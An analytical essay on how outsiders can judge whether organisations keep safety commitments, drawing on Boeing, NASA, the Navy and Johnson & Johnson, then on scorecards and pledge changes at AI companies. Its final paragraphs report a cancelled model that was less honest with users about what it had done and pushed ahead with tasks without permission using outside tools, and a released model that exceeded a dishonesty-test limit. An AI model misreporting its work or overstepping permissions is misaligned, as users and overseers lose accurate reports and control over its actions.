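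The FAA delegates much of its checking of new aircraft to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2016, one of these representatives at Boeing raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but only inside the company. In a survey that Boeing ran the same year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS.

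Outsiders had some warning. In January 2013 regulators grounded another new Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery fires, and accident investigators later blamed both Boeing's safety assumptions and the FAA's oversight. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, most of them about failures to correct or prevent known problems. Boeing settled them for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it did not improve. Together these sums were less than 0.05% of its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations. The survey and the notes from 2013 would have been much more informative, but outsiders could not see them. A check of formal compliance would not have helped either, since the FAA's draft review of how it had certified MCAS, written after the first crash, found no breach of its rules.

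The evidence that the merger changed Boeing's character is weaker than the popularity of that explanation suggests. The merger came 14 years before Boeing launched the MAX, and much of the testimony comes from people who contacted the investigators after the crashes, when people were looking for a cause. The threat from Airbus fits the timing better, because Boeing reversed its plans within months of that threat. The role of delegated certification is also hard to assess, because the committee did not examine how it worked at other manufacturers.

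The Boeing managers who approved MCAS seem to have underestimated the risk, at a time when taking it seriously would have been expensive and slow. A simple trade of safety for profit doesn't explain their decision very well. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than it could have saved by relying on one sensor. Boeing could also be cautious when it recognized a danger. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, it suspended MAX test flights because a supplier might have sent faulty engine parts.

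### NASA and the normalization of deviance

NASA had no shareholders or profits to protect. In the 1960s it landed astronauts on the Moon and had a reputation for the best safety engineering in the world. It later lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke up shortly after launch on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, because insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had known about both problems for years.

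The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains the term as the gradual redefinition of something anomalous as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the same process for the O-rings and the foam:

1. The original design allowed for neither damaged seals nor falling foam, so the first case of each broke the specifications.
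2. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and let flights continue with a temporary fix or none.
3. That decision set a precedent. When the damage happened again, they treated it as something the shuttle was known to do. After Challenger, NASA even had a formal label, "in-family", for problems within its past experience.
4. Worse damage that did not destroy a shuttle became evidence of a safety margin, which widened the range of damage that seemed acceptable.
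5. Managers lowered the official danger rating, and time and money went to problems with higher ratings.

NASA marked the O-ring problem as closed in its reporting system the month before Challenger's launch. In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's final flight, a large piece of foam hit a booster, and managers gave the event a less serious rating than they had given similar ones before.

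The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board thought the comparison could be made only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, usually after several uneventful flights, and each decision looked reasonable.

Once a fault had become normal, anyone who worried about it had to prove that flying was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended a delay because of the cold. They had little data on how cold affected the seals, partly because tests had never been a priority. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters, replied: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"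 Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. In 2003, engineers wanted photographs of Columbia's wing in orbit but never got them. They had to show a "mandatory need" for the photographs, although they needed them to find out how bad the damage was.

Schedule pressure affected NASA even though it had no profit motive. The agency depended on politicians who approved ambitious plans and then limited the budget, and before Columbia's last flight it was struggling to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. Budget cuts also reduced the safety staff who might have objected.

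NASA's managers also read too much into their successes. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle launch. By the method used earlier for AI releases, the 24 safe flights before it are compatible with a risk of up to 11.7% per flight. The 87 safe flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters lower that limit only to 3.4%. Overall, NASA lost 2 of 135 shuttle flights, or about 1.5%. At that rate, there was a 70% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely and a 27% chance of completing the next 87, so neither run should have reassured anyone much. The damage to seals and tiles on earlier flights was better evidence of the risk, but NASA counted those flights as successes.

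Outsiders had more warning about NASA than about either company. Its official safety panel complained in 1985 that the agency was treating the shuttle, an experimental vehicle, as a routine one. After Challenger, NASA set up a new headquarters safety office, but congressional auditors found in 1990 that safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. A review team wrote in 1999 that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force noted that no independent safety body could halt a launch. The reviewers did not all agree, since the safety panel had approved of the programme's cost-saving changes in 1996. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA said in its first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the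 Board found that this was not true in practice.

Normalization of deviance makes it harder to infer an organization's hidden type. NASA's staff sincerely wanted the astronauts to survive, but that did not protect the astronauts because the staff's idea of what counted as safe had shifted. An AI developer could drift in the same way if its models kept breaking a minor safety rule without doing harm and it relaxed the rule each time. It could then honestly say that it had never knowingly released a dangerous model.

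*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter applying her theory to Columbia, so the Columbia findings do not independently confirm it. The documents behind the chapter, such as those showing the lowered danger ratings, are stronger evidence than the chapter's agreement with her theory.

### The Navy's reactors and submarines

The US submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed, a real sacrifice during the Cold War. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, an account of a congressional hearing.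 This record excludes the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full certification.

Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover set up in 1948, is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear engines. By 2003 it had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about one per 1,800 reactor-years, or one every 18 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. No AI company could build up a record nearly as long.

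The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared both Navy programmes with NASA and attributed their success mainly to who could refuse exceptions to safety requirements. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled its own engineering and safety work, so the same managers had to balance cost, schedule and risk. In the Navy, a separate technical authority owns the safety requirements. A SUBSAFE manager who wants an exception needs approval from both that authority and the organization that verifies compliance. Both Navy programmes grant few exceptions.

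The Navy also works to remember past accidents. SUBSAFE staff are trained every year on the loss of the Thresher, and Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident by 2003. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, and the organization had only four in its first 55 years. Its leaders expect management to look for objections to a technical decision when nobody dissents.

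NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team closely examined the Navy's SUBSAFE program in the second half of 2002. The team reported on 20 December, six weeks before Columbia was lost. NASA had looked for a better model before the disaster, so indifference alone doesn't explain the difference between the two organizations.

The comparison is limited because Naval Reactors had decades to refine its technology, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that had spent only about three years in orbit in total. The Board also describes SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, and the Navy did not have to compete for customers. The Navy's record therefore suggests that an organization can keep the incentives of the people who make safety decisions from changing, at least when a government is willing to pay for it, but it does not show that good character survives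 a change in incentives.

Even this system missed a deception that lasted about three decades. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry that cast steel parts for submarine hulls pleaded guilty to fraud, having falsified strength tests since 1985. The Navy had relied on the false results, though it knew of no hull failure they had caused.

### Tylenol in 1982 and in 2009

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose McNeil unit made the drug, warned the public and recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost about $100 million. It then reintroduced Tylenol in tamper-resistant packaging. Business schools have taught the recall as a model of corporate responsibility ever since. The company often credited its "Credo", a 1943 statement that puts patients and other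 customers ahead of shareholders.

The recall was expensive, but with seven people dead and the deaths front-page news, an opportunistic company might well have done the same. Tylenol's sales had collapsed, so much of the recalled stock was close to worthless. Leaving it on the shelves could have destroyed a brand that held about a third of the market, and Tylenol regained most of its share within about a year. In terms of the earlier inequality, the company gave up $100 million to protect something worth far more. But its managers acted quickly, and they could not be sure the brand would recover, since some advertising experts thought it was finished. The recall deserves some weight as evidence, though less than its fame suggests.

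In 2008 and 2009 customers complained about a musty smell from some of McNeil's medicines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later criticized the unit for taking too long to investigate. In 2009 McNeil also learned more about a batch of Motrin, another painkiller, that might not dissolve properly. It hired contractors to buy the packets from shops, telling them to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. McNeil formally recalled the batch in July. In April 2010 it recalled more than 136 million bottles of children's liquid medicine, some of which may have contained metal particles, and stopped production at the Pennsylvania plant that made them. William Weldon, then Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, told a House committee that the company had let the public down. In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicine and paid $25 million.

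Johnson & Johnson had changed a lot since 1982. James Burke, who led the company through the poisonings, had retired in 1989. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $16.6 billion for Pfizer's consumer business, which it combined with McNeil. Former employees later told journalists that cost-cutting had weakened quality control. Outsiders could have learned something from customers' complaints and the FDA's inspections of McNeil's factories, but hardly anything from the 1982 recall.

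The two situations also differed enough that a company could have handled the first very well and the second badly without any change in its values. In 1982 a stranger had caused the harm, and the case was national news. In 2009 McNeil itself was at fault, few people knew about the problem, and nobody had established that it had killed anyone. Similarly, an AI company's good response to a public scandal is weak evidence of how it would handle a problem that only its own staff have noticed.

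### Testing the usual explanations

People usually blame such failures on new leaders, new sources of revenue or tighter budgets, schedule pressure, or weak inspection. The table shows the extent to which each was present in the five cases.

| Case | New leaders | Pressure from money | Schedule pressure | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | Gradual turnover | Strong, from fees and consulting | Little sign of it | Rival firms reviewed its work |
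| Boeing | Yes, after the 1997 merger | Strong, from Airbus | Strong | Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking |
| NASA | Several changes, same pattern | Strong, from budget cuts | Strong | Safety staff depended on the programmes they checked |
| Navy programmes | Few and long-serving at Naval Reactors | Weak | Little sign of it | Separate authority with power to refuse |
| Johnson & Johnson | Yes | Reported cost-cutting after 2006 | Little sign of it | The FDA inspected but was slow to act |

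New leadership explains the least. NASA had several administrators in the seventeen years between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that retirements, resignations and transfers would not fix the agency. Naval Reactors changed directors three times without an accident, while Moody's loosened its ratings under largely the same managers. A new leader may well matter by deliberately changing what the organization rewards, as Stonecipher said he did, but much of the effect then comes from the change in rewards.

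Financial pressure is a better explanation, since it was present in all four organizations that failed and much weaker in the Navy. But nearly every organization is under some financial pressure, including Andersen's rivals, so it does little to predict which will fail next. Schedule pressure was important at Boeing and NASA but does not explain Andersen's failure, because Andersen feared losing a client rather than missing a deadline.

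In every case of decline, somebody inside the organization knew about the problem early. Andersen's auditors had listed the false entries, a Boeing employee had questioned MCAS, NASA's engineers had asked for a delay or for photographs, and McNeil had received complaints from its customers. The most useful explanation is that the people who knew could not stop the work, and those who could also had to answer for its cost, its schedule or the client's goodwill. The Navy gave the power to refuse to someone other than the people with those responsibilities. This explanation resembles the argument for changing how auditors are appointed and paid, but the support for it here comes largely from one contrasting case, the Navy.

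Five cases are too few to separate the explanations, which can overlap. At NASA, for example, tight budgets created schedule pressure and also weakened inspection. A different set of cases might rank the explanations differently.

### Cases chosen by how they ended

All five histories are famous because of how they ended, four at least partly in failure and one in an unusually long success. Nobody writes a long inquiry into an auditor that gave in to a client once without consequences, or into an aircraft maker that faced the same pressure as Boeing but fitted a second sensor. Case histories can therefore show how trusted institutions change, but not how often they do.

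This matters most for warning signs. Andersen, Boeing and NASA had all received serious public criticism before their last disasters, so a reader could easily conclude that such criticism predicts disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of respected organizations are heading for a disaster in the next ten years, and that 90% of these have already had a regulator's penalty or a damning outside review. Suppose that 30% of the others have had one too. The chance that an organization with such a mark against it is heading for disaster is then

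(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The sign is real evidence, because it triples the risk, but a forecaster who predicted disaster every time would be wrong about 94% of the time. Someone who read only the histories of disasters would see the sign in nine out of ten and never learn about the false alarms.

Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. They search thousands of documents for a memo that warned of the accident, but large organizations produce many memos warning of things that never happen. The institutions investigators work for have interests as well. Democratic staff wrote the account of Boeing, and Andersen agreed to let the SEC publish its findings as part of a settlement.

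Comparisons like Eisenberg and Macey's are a partial remedy because they include the auditors that did not collapse. A fuller remedy would be to list organizations by the reputation they had before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them through changes in ownership, competition and stakes. Egan and colleagues were able to do something similar for financial advisers because regulators keep a file on every one, but no comparable register exists of organizations that had to choose between safety and something they badly wanted.

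## How AI companies score against their published commitments

Several research groups have each scored many AI companies by the same rules. They chose the companies for their prominence, whereas the case histories cover companies chosen for how they turned out.

Outsiders can score a company's disclosure (what it publishes about its practices), its wording (how firmly it commits itself) or its conduct (what it does). Forecasters care most about conduct, but it is the hardest to observe, so most published scores measure disclosure or wording.

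### The White House commitments

In 2023 the US government secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

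They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Scoring at random would have produced agreement about half the time, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

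The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 met this commitment automatically because they make no models that produce either. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities. An opportunistic company would also report them, as advertising, so the point has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although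 its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### When silence counts as zero

A company scored zero on an indicator if its documents showed too little or if the researchers found none. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept a promise in full and still scored zero. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, because describing defences in detail may help attackers.

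How much a zero reveals depends on how often companies publish evidence of good practice. Imagine that half of all companies protect their weights well, and that a fifth of those publish enough to earn a point. The chance that a company with a zero protects its weights well is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

or 44%, hardly lower than the 50% an observer would have assumed without any score. If nine-tenths of the well-protected companies published their evidence, the same zero would lower the estimate to 9%.

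*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated how much 13 companies disclose, using 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Yet IBM had earned only 53% for its White House commitments, including a zero for protecting model weights. A company can apparently be very open about how it builds its models while offering little evidence that it kept a particular promise.

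Disclosure scores also change quickly. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators make the two years hard to compare, but some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies rated in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-last in 2025, so their early rankings were a poor guide to their later ones. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports for the index and engaged more with its researchers. A company's score may therefore rise only because it put more work into reporting.

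### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The nonprofit SaferAI has examined the wording of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

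Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped third-placed G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. Low scores are less damning than they look because the criteria describe standards that other industries took decades to develop.

One reason for the low scores is vague wording. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a promise unless they know what triggers it and what the company must then do. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, set one danger level at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the number, so outsiders have no figure to compare a model's effect with. The later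 version also states that the company's arguments for a model's safety "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google DeepMind could comply with even if it never updated them.

Most of the frameworks similarly leave pausing to the company's discretion. A company can keep a perfect record on a promise like that whatever it does, so the record is no evidence of what kind of company it is. It is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

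Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if its commitments matched those of the highest-scoring company on each criterion. The ceiling was 54%, higher than any real company's score, because different companies are strong on different subjects. For example, if one company scores 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%, their averages are 50% and 30%, but the ceiling is 70%.

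The 54% is therefore good evidence that companies could publish much stronger promises, since at least one company has already published each of them. It is weaker evidence that a single company could keep them all, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

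A company can also score well for its wording and still behave poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework as written, so a company could earn credit for setting danger thresholds even if they were too high to be useful. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. Anthropic ranked first for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the pause commitment that the company dropped the following February.

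Scores that reward strongly worded commitments may favour the wrong companies. Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a written commitment it would not follow. A company that replaced such a commitment with a frank account of its intentions would probably lose points under SaferAI's criteria, even though outsiders could then predict its behaviour more accurately.

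### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closest of these studies to grading conduct. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Some indicators concern wording or disclosure, but others concern the tests a company has run, its models' results on safety benchmarks, and serious incidents involving its products.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then each gave the companies a letter grade in every area they reviewed, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers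 agreed.

The table compares the results with those of the previous two editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
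| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies have kept the same order, but the scores of lower-ranked companies have been much less stable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. Its practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much, so some of the movement probably comes from changes in the evidence, the indicators and the panel.

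The Summer 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The grades barely reflect this. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the winter and summer editions, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade also covers how the company identifies and manages risks, and reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. The reviewer's comment was therefore a better guide than the grade to whether Anthropic would pause.

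The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in Cumming's (2025) press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. The panel consists of six academics and the president of Encode, a youth-led group that also campaigns for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

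These views affect what the index rewards. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Because reviewers choose their own weights, nobody outside the panel knows how much either counted. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can add their own safety controls. None of this makes the factual findings wrong. Anyone can check the weakened pause pledges in published documents, but the choice between a C and a D depends more on the reviewers' standards.

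Even the parts of the index that deal with conduct depend heavily on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This can put a candid company at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to explain when outside safety testing takes place relative to its own use of a model, and it admitted that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Its main recommendations to the other companies do not mention the problem, though some of them may well have it too.

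### How the rankings compare

Large, well-known developers do best in most of these studies, but the order below the top depends on what the researchers measured.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework wording (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | Middle group |
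| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | Middle group |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | Middle group |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | Middle group |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | Middle group |
| IBM | 53% | – | – | Top group |
| xAI | – | 16% | F | Bottom group |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F | Bottom group |

Eight companies (the first six in the table, plus Nvidia and Cohere) appear in both the White House study and SaferAI's ratings. The rank correlation between their two sets of scores is 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. The agreement could reflect how committed each company is to safety, but it could also reflect the size of its policy staff, since a large staff helps a company both document what it does and write a thorough framework.

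The studies are also less independent than they look. The AI Safety Index assesses frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the Index's own panel decides the grades. Wang and colleagues based their method on the transparency index, and two of them also worked on its 2025 edition. So when two of these rankings agree, the second adds less evidence than an independent study would.

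Where the rankings differ, the reason is often clear. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework commits it to more detailed analysis of how harm could occur. The AI Safety Index, which also considers research and incidents, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI's own ratings are also difficult to compare over time, because the first edition, covered in Chow's (2024) *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, considered all kinds of public documents, while the later one considers only frameworks.

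### Whether scores predict later conduct

A few promises are simple enough for outsiders to check directly, such as the one companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies eventually signed, and eight of them had failed to publish one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework when the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026. Whether a company published a framework is a real difference in conduct, although publishing a document is much easier than delaying a model.

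No published study appears to have tested whether any of these scores predicts what a company will do later. Stelling and colleagues leave the relationship between strong commitments and practice to future research. A proper test would record companies' scores at a fixed date, wait until some of their commitments became hard to keep, and check whether higher-scoring companies kept theirs more often. There would be few companies to compare, and the top companies' scores are often almost identical, as with Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33%.

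Anyone scoring companies on their commitments would also have to account for companies that made none. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges have the four highest grades in the AI Safety Index. This doesn't make a high grade a bad sign, because four of the five companies below them had never published a framework that could contain such a pledge. But a high grade did not indicate that a company would leave its pledge intact.

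## What AI companies did when a commitment became costly

None of the published scores measures what an AI company does when keeping a promise would hurt its business, but several companies have now been in that position. Four facts help judge each case: whether the commitment was specific, whether keeping it would have lost the company money or competitive position, whether the company changed it before it applied, and whether the company disclosed and explained the change. A company that rewrites a promise shortly before it applies has technically not broken it, so the timing of revisions matters as much as the number of breaches. If the company discloses the change, outsiders can at least correct their forecasts of its behaviour.

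### OpenAI's computing power and its nonprofit

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. This could mean 20% of a year's secured computing power every year, or that amount spread over all four years. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units a year and that its use doubled annually from 100 units in the first year, for a total of 1,500 over four years. The team would receive 80 units, about 5% of the total, under the first reading, and 20 units, about 1%, under the second.

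OpenAI still seems to have fallen short of its promise. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power. That month the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI published no figures that would show whether it had kept the promise, and it had not announced any change to it. Keeping the promise meant continually giving the team computing power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for products.

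OpenAI's change of legal structure was much more public. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a business that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, because the investor SoftBank reserved the right to invest that much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

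OpenAI partly reversed the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge it. Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit appoints the business's board and owns about 26% of the business, but the limit on investors' returns is gone. Someone who predicted in 2019 that OpenAI would keep both nonprofit control and the limit would have been right only about formal control. The nonprofit seems to have kept that control largely because the attorneys general could object, so its survival is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without outside pressure.

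### Limits on weapons, dishonesty and military use

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise closed off a growing market, and it stayed in Google's AI principles for almost seven years. In February 2025 Google removed both exclusions. It explained the new principles in general terms, citing global competition for AI leadership and the need for companies and democratic governments to work together on national security.

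Google has also been late with safety documents. In the 2023 White House commitments, it promised to publish reports on significant new models. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first report on the model's tests about three weeks later. Publishing on time would have required little sacrifice, so the delay is weak evidence of how Google would act when it had more to gain from breaking a commitment.

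xAI set an unusually clear limit in its safety framework of August 2025. It would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. The company later released a model that scored above the limit. A number makes such a breach visible without any argument about motives. This number was also lenient, since a model could fail the test 49% of the time and still qualify, so missing it is more telling than narrowly missing a demanding standard would be.

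Anthropic kept a similar limit under heavy pressure. It barred the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Department of War demanded that it lift the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The restrictions were narrower than Google's old pledge, because Anthropic accepted other military work, and the refusal won the company some admirers. But an opportunist would probably have given in rather than antagonize the government, so the likelihood ratio is higher than in most of these cases.

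### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Many people had understood the commitment simply. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described it as a pledge to stop building AI tools whose capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

Anthropic's commitment was more specific than most, although it had an escape clause, and keeping it could have been extremely expensive. Anthropic changed it before any model had triggered a pause, published the new policy, and explained at some length its argument about less careful rivals. Three of the four facts are therefore clear, and none of them amounts to a breach, but anyone who had relied on the commitment could no longer do so.

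Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if it rested on something the company could not have known in 2023. By its own account, it already had less careful rivals then, and its founders had left one of them. By 2026 the race was tighter, and governments had not imposed the common rules Anthropic hoped for. Those changes are real, but they are also the conditions under which Anthropic's promise to pause on its own would have mattered, since nobody would have needed it if governments had forced everyone to pause. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, took the harshest view, saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

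An earlier, less famous revision is harder to defend. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied a stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude some thefts by its own employees. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt publicly pointed out the change. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since trusted insiders are very hard to stop. But Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and publicized the revision much less than the new protections.

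### Two models held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back finished models. In each case the company gave something up, though no specific published promise clearly required it to.

The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚*, summarizes Amodei's account of how Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026, but its safeguards against misuse for hacking were not ready. It gave partners restricted access in April and released a model of the class to the public in June. Amodei says the company held it back for about four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

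Four months of sales is a lot in an industry where new models appear every few weeks. But Anthropic could still use the model itself during the delay, so it gave up revenue and some of its commercial lead without necessarily giving up any of its technical lead. It also had selfish reasons to wait, since it would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation if criminals had used the model to break into banks or hospitals. A purely self-interested company with good legal advice might have held the model back for a month or two, but a four-month delay is harder to explain by self-interest.

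In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave up an improvement in capability by cancelling it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the day the story broke.

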